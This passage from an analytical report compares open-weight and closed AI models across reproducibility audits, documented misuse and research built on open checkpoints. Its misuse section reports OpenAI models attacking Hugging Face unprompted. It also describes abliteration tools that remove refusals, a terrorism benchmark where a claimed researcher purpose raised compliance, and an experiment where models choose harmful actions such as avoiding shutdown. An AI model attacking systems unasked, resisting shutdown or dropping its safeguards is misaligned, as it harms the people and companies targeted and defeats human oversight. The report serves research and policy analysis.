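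These categories don't isolate the effect of closed models. The access category includes restrictive or unclear licences for code and data as well as closed programming interfaces, and the version category covers datasets and ordinary software as well as models. The problems also overlap. Of the papers with an access problem, 43.5% also lacked version information, so fixing one problem would often leave the other.

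The following table combines the evidence from the audits and reruns.

| Obstacle | How common it is | Would open weights remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider has withdrawn the model | 5 of the 18 studies that Angermeir and colleagues tried; 34.3% of the closed-model papers in Dong and colleagues' audit | Yes, if someone keeps a copy and can run it |
| Model changes under the same name | A jump of up to 43% in one test | Yes, if researchers run their own copy |
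| Paper does not identify the exact model | 86% of closed-model mentions | Only partly |
| Code or data is missing or incomplete | 50 of 85 papers; 35.5% of 640 papers had code problems | No |
| Supporting software versions are missing | 6 of 18 studies | No |
| Results vary too much between runs | The study of security flaws | No |

Open weights only partly make up for vague reporting. Dong and colleagues found that 19% of open-weight mentions did not give the model's size. If a paper identifies a model only as "Llama 3", a reader can download each version and see which one matches the published results, whereas the possible versions of a closed model may all be unavailable.

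Missing code is therefore the biggest obstacle to repeating software engineering studies, and authors could fix it without help from AI companies. There are some signs that they are doing so. In the papers that Siddiq and colleagues examined, the share with code problems fell from 44.1% in 2023 to 31.4% in 2025, while the share with version problems rose to 40.8%. The later papers came only from three top conferences, which may explain some of the improvement. If the improvement continues, withdrawn models will cause a larger share of the remaining failures.

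Rerunning these studies requires only a model's weights, so the audits add little to the case for also publishing training data. Most of the open models researchers use are not fully open. Meta's models, whose training data is not public, appear in 15,126 of the 22,883 language-processing papers that used an open-weight model.

Open weights also do not help much if researchers rely on a hosting company to run them. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested eight open models through one commercial host. Within ten weeks the host had withdrawn four of them, so the study can no longer be run as described. Many researchers could regain access to one of the four, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights, by running it themselves.

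Sarkar's study also shows that a result can be fragile even when the model is available. Sarkar ranked the eight models by how consistently they identified the structure of a prompt. When Sarkar repeatedly redrew the sample of prompts, the least consistent model stayed last 99% of the time, but the four in the middle kept their places only 27% to 48% of the time. Combining the test runs in a different but equally reasonable way changed the figures for four models. Making such a ranking more reliable would require more prompts, because rerunning the study on identical weights would not help.

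### What a failed rerun means

An experiment that nobody can rerun may still have been done correctly and reached a true conclusion, and other evidence may support that conclusion. But readers lose one way of finding mistakes. Dong and colleagues say they examined only whether experiments can be rerun, not whether the claims are true.

They are less careful in describing Angermeir and colleagues' results, writing that none of 85 studies could be fully reproduced. Angermeir and colleagues tried to reproduce only 18 of the 85 and got five to run. The other 80 studies might contain many correct results.

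A rerun that gives a different number is weaker evidence against the original study than it may seem. In at least four of the five working studies, Angermeir and colleagues had to guess the model snapshot or use a different one, so they were partly testing whether the claim held for another model. The study of text-search patterns failed the stricter test because 21 of its 26 results fell outside the expected range, but its broader trends still held, such as better scores when the model had more attempts.

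The reversal in the code summary study is different because it affects what programmers should do. It could mean that the prompting method never worked well for Python and PHP, or that it helped on the older version but not on the newer one. Researchers with the original weights could find out which by running both versions side by side. Without those weights, the safest conclusion is that the advice does not apply to every version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

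### Who can afford to run open models

Moving research to open-weight models would replace one kind of dependence with another, because someone has to pay for the hardware. Researchers already favour small models. Models with 7 or 8 billion weights, which can run on a single graphics processor, make up 44% of the open-weight mentions for which Dong and colleagues could identify the model's size.

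Use of the largest open-weight models is concentrated in fewer institutions than use of closed models or small open-weight ones. Dong and colleagues measured this with the Gini index, which is 0 if every institution accounts for an equal share of use and approaches 1 if a single institution accounts for all of it. In 2026 the index was 0.90 for open-weight models with more than 70 billion weights, and 0.82 to 0.83 for closed models and small open-weight ones. Use of closed models has become less concentrated since 2021, when their index was 0.98.

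Dong and colleagues also found that countries where a larger share of papers used open-weight models tended to be richer. In 2025, a share ten percentage points higher was associated with about 32% higher income per person, compared with 33% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. For closed models in 2025 the figure was 14%, which could be due to chance. Countries that relied more on older and much smaller models, such as Google's BERT from 2018, tended to be poorer.

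Dong and colleagues suggest that the use of closed models is less tied to wealth because a paid interface requires no investment in local hardware. That is plausible, but their data supports it only weakly. In 2024 the link with wealth was stronger for closed models than for open-weight ones, at 26% against 20%. Of the 20 places with the most research, only Japan, Switzerland, Taiwan and Brazil used closed models more often than open-weight ones, and the first three are rich. The analysis also shows only that wealth and model choice are correlated, and both may depend on something else, such as the kind of research a country does.

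Access to hardware still limits who can check a result. A university without its own processors can rent them or pay a host to run an open-weight model, but then it faces the problem Sarkar had. Closed models cost money too. Each rerun of the code translation study cost about $30, so Angermeir and colleagues stopped after 15 runs instead of 30.

### Reporting checklists

Several groups have responded with lists of what authors should report. Dong and colleagues' list has 12 items, and authors fill it in separately for each model they use.

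- For every model, they give the exact name and version, its role in the study, the date they used it, the prompts, the settings, and the number of runs with the variation between them.
- For a model on someone else's servers, they add the platform and how they reached it, whether the provider has announced a shutdown date, how others could repeat the work after that date, and how much use the study made of the model and at what cost.
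- For a model they ran themselves, they add the hardware and computing time, along with the exact checkpoint, numerical precision and software versions.

The plan for repeating the work after a model is shut down is the most useful addition. Authors can publish all the model's raw answers, test a named open-weight substitute and report the results, or state that exact repetition will be impossible. Dong and colleagues compared their list with four existing ones, including those of the major AI conferences NeurIPS and AAAI. None of the four included questions about shutdown dates or what happens afterwards.

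Publishing a model's raw answers takes little effort and lets readers recheck the scoring, look for errors and try other statistical methods even after the model is no longer available. But they cannot run new prompts on it, so they cannot find out whether a result depended on the wording of the prompts. An open-weight substitute can help them test this.

Other checklists concentrate on describing the original experiment. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* has 14 core items, including the model's identity, its settings and whether it could remember earlier conversations. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) separates what authors must report, such as which model they used and for what, from what they should report. Wolfrath and colleagues want medical journals to require exact model version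 names, as clinical studies give the lot numbers of drugs. For work that must stay repeatable for a long time, they recommend using an open-weight model and storing the weights with the paper.

A completed checklist does not guarantee that a study used a fixed model version. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations can worsen distributional fit* (2026) includes answers to the behavioural science checklist. It gives the model names and access dates, but notes that the names might later point to different versions.

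Dong and colleagues ask reviewers to treat missing items as gaps to fill rather than reasons to reject a paper. They are especially concerned about the cost item, because reviewers might look down on studies with small budgets. They also want the list to stay short enough for researchers with few resources to complete.

Experience with badges suggests that authors and reviewers may not apply such standards consistently. Angermeir and colleagues found that about half of the papers with a badge for reusable materials no longer met its requirements a year after the conferences. In Siddiq and colleagues' sample, 17 of the 34 papers with badges in 2025 lacked some version information, a slightly higher share than among all papers that year. The share may be higher partly because missing software versions are easier to spot when the code is public. Checklists will probably work better if reviewers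 compare the answers with the code and try to run it.

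## Observed misuse of downloadable models

Experiments on safeguards show what an attacker could do with a downloaded model, but not how many people try or what they achieve. Altered models are easy to count because their makers advertise them, but harm from open models is much harder to count. The best evidence of harm concerns sexual images rather than hacking or terrorism.

### How many altered models there are

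In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", as Stokel-Walker reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). All three labels mean that someone has removed the model's safeguards. Abliteration edits the weights to remove the internal signal that leads a model to refuse, and Heretic is a program that automates abliteration.

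The number of such models seems to have grown quickly. According to an unsigned article on Puresource News, NCITE, an American counterterrorism research centre, counted about 600 in 2024 and over 6,000 in 2026. The article is a weak source, so the tenfold rise is only a rough indication.

Altered models are still a small share of the site. The July count is about one in 500 of the 3,192,960 models listed on Hugging Face's *Models* page in autumn 2026. But some are popular. Three of the first 21 models on the site's trending list had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names. One of these, a version of a Qwen image model, had 2.18 million downloads, and another, a version of a Qwen language model, had 1.73 million.

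Download figures are an unreliable measure of how many people use altered models. An abliterated copy of one DeepSeek model had 27,100 downloads, compared with 117,000 for the original and 1.38 million for a compressed copy of the original from another uploader. The abliterated copy's share is nearly a fifth if only it and the original are counted, but below 2% if all three are. Automated systems also fetch the same files repeatedly, so the number of downloads is not the number of users.

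### What Hugging Face forbids and removes

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, break into them or write malicious code. The word "designed" makes this rule hard to apply, since a model that answers every request may have been built for no particular purpose. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, consider AI models one of the hardest things for a platform to govern, because a model can both contain objectionable content and be an open-ended tool.

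In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name said it was for offensive hacking. A month later, Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, along with an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1. Other uploaders also advertised models for attacks, and the makers of one claimed that it had written working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one model and left the others. If the two GLM-5.3 versions differed mainly in name, the removal did little to limit what people could download.

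People also have lawful reasons to want a model that never refuses. Security teams test their own systems, researchers study how refusal works, and novelists write about crime. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that it "turns a model into an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped lay the basis for abliteration, said he was torn about whether sites should host the resulting models.

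Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip the safeguards from a model themselves, but sees a difference between that and giving everyone access to stripped models. This is a good argument for moderation as long as altering a model takes some skill, but it weakens as programs like Heretic make altering one easier.

### Sexual images

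The record of harm is clearest for image models. People had been using Civitai, a site for sharing these models, to make pornography of others without their consent. In May 2025, after pressure from payment processors, the site announced a ban on models made to reproduce real people's likenesses. Civitai's users organised to save the models, and by July they had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (2025).

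Journalists then sent Hugging Face links to some of the worst examples. The company removed only some of them and did not ban the most active uploaders, as Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* (2025) describes. A year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* (2026) reported that many such tools were still on the site. All these image models are open-weight.

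Nobody knows how many images people made with these models, or how many victims there were. But people built the models to imitate particular individuals, so they are much stronger evidence of harmful intent than a language model with its refusals removed. The episode also supports Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 judgement that open image models add considerably to the risk of fake sexual images. It also illustrates how little a ban on one site achieves when users already have copies.

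The most serious misuse is the creation of child abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and reports such material, counted more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted to a single dark-web forum in one month of 2023. Its analysts judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal under British law. The charity warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then work offline, where no one could detect them.

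Stable Diffusion is the model most closely associated with this material, and its early versions were close to fully open. Their developers published the weights and code, and the training images came from a public index of web links. Offenders could adapt the finished model with a small set of pictures, so there is little reason to think that the index or the training code helped them much.

### Fraud and cyberattacks

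Cases in which investigators can name the language model used in a crime are rarer. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LameHug, a malicious program that attackers had emailed to government bodies. The program sent requests to an open-weight Qwen model through Hugging Face's online interface, and the model wrote commands for collecting information and documents from the victim's computer. The Ukrainian team linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to the Russian hacking group APT28.

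The attackers misused an open-weight model to write commands for listing a computer's files. This probably added little to what they could do, because such commands are simple and a state hacking group could have written them itself. They ran the model on someone else's server, where the host could in principle have seen their requests.

Another widely reported case, a program called PromptLock, turned out to be a research prototype from New York University. The security company ESET had announced it in August 2025 as the first ransomware found to use AI. The program ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b.

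At least two known cases of misuse involve a fully open language model, GPT-J, which EleutherAI trained on its own public collection of text and released in 2021. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from an abusive internet forum and used it to write thousands of new posts there, without telling the other users that a model was writing them. In 2023 the email security company SlashNext reported that a seller on a criminal forum was advertising WormGPT, a chatbot for writing fraudulent emails. The seller said it was based on GPT-J. SlashNext tested the tool and found its emails persuasive, but did not identify any victims.

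In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two later versions of WormGPT, one built on Mistral's open-weight Mixtral and the other on xAI's closed Grok. This is consistent with criminals choosing the most capable model they can get, whatever its developer has published. GPT-J was one of the best downloadable language models of its time, but today's fully open models are not among the best available for download.

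Some of the most serious documented attacks used closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. The attack ran through Anthropic's own servers, so the company could estimate Claude's share of the work, which it put at 80–90%.

Some of the largest AI-driven break-ins of 2026 happened without anyone misusing a model. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible for a July attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had asked them to attack the company. Hugging Face contained the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, according to *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026). Any fair assessment of open-weight models in cybersecurity has to include defensive uses like this.

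The release of GLM-5.3 more directly tested the fear that a strong open-weight model would set off a wave of attacks. More than a month after the weights came out, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. Then, in late October, there was a rush of disclosures of serious flaws in widely used software, followed by a suspected theft of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. Lambert considers cryptocurrency theft a poor indicator of new harm because thieves have been robbing the industry for years.

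The software flaws are also weak evidence of misuse. Some affected PHP, a programming language used for much of the web, and GitLab, a service where programmers store their code. Lambert notes that people are building fixes as more flaws become known. A rise in disclosures may mean defenders are finding flaws before criminals do.

### Terrorism

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works with technology companies to counter terrorist use of the internet, has tested how readily AI models help with attacks. In July 2026 it published the pilot results of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. The testers graded nearly 2,500 replies from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Other people had already removed the safeguards from two of the open-weight models.

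The requests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list. Each was a single text message, with no follow-up and no attempt to get past a refusal. The testers worded each request in three ways, with the user stating a wish to cause harm, giving no purpose, or claiming to be a researcher.

| What the testers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Replies that refused completely | 57% |
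| Replies that gave a warning and then the full answer | 15% |
| Replies that helped more than an ordinary web search would | About a third |
| Compliance when the user stated a harmful purpose | 17% |
| Compliance when the user claimed to be a researcher | 42% |
| Compliance of the two models without safeguards | 89% and 100% |

Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests on topics such as avoiding detection. Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, were the safest, followed closely by the open-weight MiniMax. An open-weight model can therefore refuse as reliably as a closed one while its safeguards are in place.

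The pilot is less useful for comparing the two classes as a whole, because it included only four closed models and single-message tests cannot show how well a provider would notice repeated attempts. Using web search as the baseline brings the benchmark closer to measuring marginal risk than most laboratory tests, but this baseline leaves out the help that existing models already give.

By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had also recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI provided practical help. These involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The totals do not separate open-weight models from closed ones, and they do not establish that the people killed would have lived if the attackers had not had AI.

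*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that the militant group Boko Haram has made AI part of its combat and daily operations. *The handler was the app* (dexteringram) retells a story from an earlier study by Juelich, which drew on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and a rival faction. In the story, a commander who had seen a motorcycle jump in a film asked a chatbot how his fighters could jump the trenches around Nigerian army bases. Mechanics tuned the motorcycles, the riders practised over their own trenches, and the group captured a base.

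The chatbot contributed to a real attack, though the idea came from a film and success also depended on mechanics and practice. The account does not identify the chatbot, so the case is not evidence for or against open models. The case is consistent with what Subrahmanian (2026) predicts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, that AI will mostly make existing activities such as planning and recruitment easier rather than transform terrorism overnight.

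### Why recorded cases mislead

Providers of closed models find more misuse partly because they can look for it. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 criminals use a closed model and 5,000 run an open-weight model on their own computers. The closed model's provider catches 10% of the first group, and the police trace 1% of the second. The public record then contains 100 cases involving the closed model and 50 involving the open-weight model, although five times as many criminals used the open-weight model.

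Investigators are also more likely to notice some kinds of use than others. LameHug came to light because the program had to contact a named model, which anyone who captured a copy of the program could identify. A fraudulent email written with a model contains no such identifier. Court cases often come months or years after the crime, so few can yet involve the models of 2026.

The bias can also make open models look worse. A journalist can search Hugging Face for altered models in an afternoon, but nobody outside a closed provider can count the conversations in which users got past its safeguards. Comparing 6,500 altered models with a few dozen published reports from closed providers would therefore be meaningless.

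The lack of recorded cases is better evidence against some harms than others. If criminals had used GLM-5.3 to shut down a country's hospitals or banks, people would have noticed the damage even without knowing which model was involved. Lambert's observation is therefore reasonable evidence that no such disaster followed the release in its first weeks, but much weaker evidence about whether thousands of small frauds became slightly easier.

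### Predictions that events can test

Researchers can predict misuse without waiting for a better record of it. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, contains nine falsifiable predictions about the first major terrorist attack to use AI for cyber, biological or chemical harm. An attack counts as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, thresholds similar to those in some AI laws. Stephen Casper, the lead author, explained the thinking behind the paper to Pazzanese (2026) in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*.

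The table sets out two expectations from that interview, and one that Lambert attributes to people who have warned most strongly about open-weight models.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The first major event will be a cyber, biological or chemical attack | A bombing or shooting of that size, planned with substantial help from AI |
| The model behind it will be either open-weight or a closed model with poor safeguards | A closed model with safeguards that testers had rated as strong beforehand |
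| Current open-weight models will cripple computer infrastructure and cause harm on a new scale | No such harm by a date agreed in advance |

The prediction about the model is harder to disprove than it looks. Casper told Pazzanese only that either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards would probably be responsible, so an attack through either kind would confirm the prediction equally well. After a disaster involving a closed model, almost everyone would call its safeguards poor, so the prediction could hardly fail unless someone had rated them before the attack.

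Testing it also requires investigators to identify the model the attacker used. They could ask a closed provider for its logs, but an attacker who ran an open-weight model on a private computer might have destroyed the only evidence.

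## Research done with open data, code and checkpoints

The case for publishing data, code and checkpoints as well as weights is that researchers can use them to study how a model came to behave as it does.

### Following a model through training

EleutherAI released the Pythia models in 2023 for studying training. They range from 70 million to 12 billion weights and were all trained on the same English text, about 300 billion tokens long. As *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (2024) describes, each model has 154 checkpoints, 144 of them saved every 1,000 training steps, and every size processed the text in the same order. *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the models, comes with a script that shows which text a model processed at each step. A researcher can therefore choose a passage, look up when the model processed it, and compare the checkpoints before and after.

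The Pythia team used its open checkpoints and training text to test whether models do better on questions whose key terms are common in that text. They found no such link in the first 65,000 steps, a little under half the run. After that, it appeared in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, but hardly at all in smaller ones. The team could have found the link with only the final weights and the training text, but they needed the intermediate checkpoints to see when it began.

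Many later studies used Pythia to examine memorisation, in which a model can continue a training passage word for word. This matters most when the passage contains private details. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tried to use runs that needed less compute to forecast which passages a large model would memorise, so that a developer could act before the full run. They gave priority to catching as many of the memorised passages as possible, because a missed passage might contain private information such as an address.

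*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) examined when memorisation happens. The usual test gives the model 32 tokens of a passage and counts a single wrong token in the continuation as failure. A token-by-token measure showed that much of the memorisation happened before step 20,000, about a seventh of the way through training, while the models were learning basic grammar or even earlier. This contradicts the idea that a model learns general rules first and memorises afterwards.

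A model may also predict a passage well simply because the passage is easy to predict. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) accounts for this by comparing text already used in training with text that comes later in the run. This comparison requires both the checkpoints and the order of the training data.

Other researchers have used checkpoints to trace how abilities develop during training. In a false-belief task, someone moves an object while a character in the story is away, and the model must predict where the character will look for it. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tracked this ability during the training of Pythia and Olmo 2, and found that progress depended on both model size and the amount of training text. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026)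 used ten checkpoints of Olmo 2 to study how well a model's internal states predict activity in the human brain. A difference in prediction accuracy between the left and right sides of the brain emerged as the model learned grammar. The researchers chose Olmo 2 because they knew of no better model under 10 billion weights with enough checkpoints.

### Tracing an answer to its source

With the training data, researchers can also look for the source of a particular answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes an Ai2 tool that finds parts of an Olmo model's answer that appear word for word in its training text. A user who doubts a date in the answer can check whether the same sentence appears in a training document.

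The training text runs to trillions of tokens, too many to read through for every question, so the tool uses a suffix array, an index of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. To find a phrase, the tool checks the middle of the index, determines which half the phrase must be in, and repeats the process on that half. About 42 steps are enough for 4 trillion positions. The tool keeps the longest matches and ranks the documents they come from using a standard search-engine formula.

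Exact matching is fast, but small changes can make it fail. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts a match, leaving only short fragments that many documents share. The researchers scored how high the true source ranked in the results, with 100% meaning it always came first. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method, though it did better on snippets of seven tokens.

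Even a long match does not prove that the model learned a sentence from the matching document, since the training data may contain hundreds of similar ones. Text without a match may also not be the model's own composition. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated an earlier experiment on passages that never appeared verbatim in a model's training text, and their model still completed 74.4% of them word for word.

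### Changing what a model reads about AI

Language models are trained on a lot of text about AI, including novels in which machines turn on their makers and research papers on how that might happen. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this text makes models behave worse. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens, whose training data differed only in the text about AI. The model trained on ordinary web text started from one the *Deep Ignorance* team had already published.

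A filter removed most of the text about AI from one model's training text. For each of the other two models, the team added invented news articles, stories and papers, which made up about 1% of the training text. The AI systems in one model's added documents behaved badly, while those in the other's considered a harmful action and decided against it.

The team then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them harmful but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 scenarios but not the other 1,503, which tested whether the models had learned more than the answers to particular questions. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

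| Training text | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that bad ones harm. The documents about badly behaved AI made no difference in scenarios they did not cover. After fine-tuning on Olmo 3's published examples, the model trained on those documents even chose the harmful action less often than the ordinary model. The benefit of the good examples persisted after fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples.

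Choosing between two written options is very different from acting, and models this small cannot carry out the complicated schemes that worry safety researchers most. The team also had the resources for only one run of each kind, so it could not measure how much the results vary by chance. Models trained on the good examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on tests of general ability.

Each run took about 20,000 processor-hours on Nvidia H100s, or $40,000 at the rental price of $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assumed for Olmo 3. The team that did the runs says open code and data from EleutherAI, Ai2 and others made the work possible.

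The team also tried a much cheaper version, adding the good examples only in an extra billion tokens at the end of the main training. The fine-tuned model then chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time, nearly as low as the 13.2% when the examples had been included throughout. Scaled by the amount of text, the extra training would take about 36 processor-hours and cost less than $100. It requires only the weights of a base model, so anyone could try it on an open-weight model. However, the team needed the original data and a full retraining to find out that ordinary web text was part of the problem.

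### Olmicro and Apertus

Few university groups can spend $40,000 on each version of a model. On November 30, 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, five fully open base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, for people with modest hardware. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the smallest trains in about a day on one machine with eight Nvidia B300 processors, and the largest in about a week on 16 such machines. The release includes 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, most 1,000 steps apart.

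Ai2 trained all five models with the same recipe so that researchers can compare sizes fairly. If a large model and a small one also differ in design and data, researchers cannot tell which difference changed the behaviour. Existing small models often have this problem. PyTorchKR's *Olmicro* (2026), a summary of the technical report, gives the example of the small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models, which learned partly from larger ones. Comparing them with bigger models therefore also measures the teacher's influence.

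Pythia's models already shared a common recipe, but they are now very weak. Even the largest does no better than guessing on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, so it is of little use for studying how models acquire such knowledge. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), which compares the order in which several families of open models acquire skills, left out the Pythia models below 410 million weights because they performed poorly. The largest Olmicro model averages 56.5 on Ai2's own set of tests, about the same as SmolLM3, a similar-sized model trained on twice as much text.

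Pythia is still better for isolating the effect of model size, because all its models were trained on the same amount of text. Ai2 trained each Olmicro model on about 2,000 tokens per weight, so the larger models saw far more text. A researcher who finds a difference between two Olmicro models cannot immediately tell whether model size or the amount of training text caused it. Comparing the smaller model with an earlier checkpoint of the larger one helps, but the larger model is then only partway through its training schedule.

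Ai2 reports that further training made the models much better at mathematics, but PyTorchKR points out that Ai2 published only the base models, without the improved versions or the code that produced them. Outsiders can try to get the same improvement but cannot check Ai2's own result directly.

Apertus is a fully open, largely publicly funded model. Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025 in two versions, with 8 and 70 billion weights. The larger version has more than twice as many weights as the largest Olmo 3, so it is useful for checking whether patterns seen in small models continue in larger ones. Its developers built controlled experiments into the training run, which Bordt and Pawelczyk say open developers rarely do. Retraining even the smaller version would cost far more than an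 experiment with Olmicro.

### Has anyone repeated a full training run?

Engineers at Google have come closest to reproducing the training of a fully open model. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) retrained the smaller Olmo 3 on about 5.93 trillion tokens, using different software and Google's own processors. Their model's prediction error on the training text stayed close to Ai2's published curve throughout and finished at almost the same value. The two models also matched on tests with unseen text. The engineers repeated the first two stages of training but not the third, which teaches the model to handle long documents, or the fine-tuning.

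At one point Google's model appeared better than the original. Tests on unseen text showed that a bug in the data-loading software had caused the model to memorise some of its training data. Without Ai2's published results for comparison, the engineers might have taken longer to notice the bug.

The rerun was not fully independent. Google used the same random starting weights as Ai2, the Ai2 team is among the authors, and Google had a commercial interest in showing that its processors could handle the run. In a separate check, the engineers used their own random starting weights, and their results again followed Ai2's curve closely, but they stopped after 3.5% of the run.

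Bordt and Pawelczyk, from the universities of Tübingen and Vienna, did a smaller but more independent test. They retrained an Olmo 2 model with 1.5 billion weights on the first 210 billion of its roughly 4 trillion tokens, using the same starting weights and the same order of text. They changed 1.8% of the text to run ten experiments at once. On questions unrelated to the experiments, their model got 55.15% right, compared with 55.51% for Ai2's model at the same stage. Stopping early lowered performance surprisingly little, since Ai2's model averaged 43.0 on a set of 16 tests at that stage and 45.8 after training on 19 times as much text.

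Five of the ten experiments replicated earlier findings by other researchers. One of these measured the effect of test questions leaking into the training text. Four copies of a question and its answer raised the model's score on such questions by about one percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19 points. Bordt and Pawelczyk checked beforehand that the experiments would not noticeably affect one another, a risk when they share one training run.

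The table compares the cost of these runs at $2 per processor-hour. The figures for Google's rerun are a rough estimate, scaled up from Tice and colleagues' run in proportion to the amount of text, because the two models are almost the same size.

| Training run | Weights | Tokens | H100 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bordt and Pawelczyk's Olmo 2 | 1.5 billion | 210 billion | 2,880 | about $6,000 |
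| One of Tice and colleagues' models | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | about 20,000 | about $40,000 |
| Google's Olmo 3 | 7 billion | 5.93 trillion | about 216,000 | about $430,000 |

Failed runs and salaries would add to these costs. No outside group seems to have retrained the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 or the larger Apertus. Hall's *Olmo 7B Replication* reports that Marin, an open-model project at Stanford, used a slightly different design in an earlier attempt to replicate Ai2's first 7-billion-weight model.

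A result that can be reproduced from the same starting weights may still have depended on luck. *PolyPythias* (2025) tested this with 45 new runs of Pythia models with up to 410 million weights, varying the starting weights and the order of the training text. Training went much the same way in most runs, though a few were outliers. Some of the original Pythia team took part, so the study is better evidence about chance than about whether outsiders can repeat the work.

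### Whether findings hold for the strongest models

Most of these models are very small by current standards. Kimi K3 has about 1,000 times as many weights as the largest Olmicro model, and the strongest closed models score higher than Kimi K3. A finding about training is much less useful if it holds only for models that few people would choose to use.

Some patterns continue as models grow. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained four sizes, from 179 million to 2.7 billion weights, and generally found that altering the data affected the larger ones more. Developers also rely on small experiments when planning expensive models. Ai2 found that a new design, Olmo Hybrid, reached the same MMLU score as the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 with 49% fewer training tokens, and is now using that research to train the next Olmo.

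Average scores can be predictable too. Ai2 fitted a trend line to the results of the four smaller Olmicro models and predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. But the largest model is only about twice the size of the next largest. The score rose from 27.4 to 56.5 as the models grew tenfold. If the line continued, a model with 27 billion weights would score about 86 and one with 270 billion about 115, which is above the maximum of 100. The trend must therefore bend at some size, but we can't tell from the small models what that size is.

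Individual abilities are harder to predict than averages. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments, practice problems in mathematics taught reasoning only to models with at least 546 million weights. In Pythia, the link between common terms and correct answers also appeared only in the larger models. Researchers who tested only smaller models would have missed both effects, so a negative result from a small model is weak evidence about a large one.

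Open models can differ from closed models in design as well as size. Ai2 trained the OlmPool models on the same data but with different designs, and found that methods for handling long documents that work well on one design may need changing for another. More training data did not remove the gaps between designs. Companies rarely disclose the designs of their closed models, so outsiders often cannot tell how closely an open model resembles them.

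The strongest models also go through much more training after the main run, including reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Tice and colleagues did not test whether the effect of their documents would last through this further training. They cite research suggesting that what a model learns in its main training is harder to change in larger models, so the effect might last.

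Findings about what makes a behaviour more or less common therefore seem more likely to carry over to closed models than exact percentages or the model size at which an ability appears. Outsiders can check some of these findings by looking for the same behaviour in a closed model's answers, but only the company that trains the model can change the training text and compare the results. To test Tice and colleagues' finding, the company could add the documents near the end of training to one copy of a model, leave them out of another, and publish the difference, without having to train a model from scratch.

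## Cases in which researchers lost access, and who sustains open models

Outside researchers need the provider's permission even to query a closed model, and they can lose that permission with little or no warning.

### Codex, March 2023

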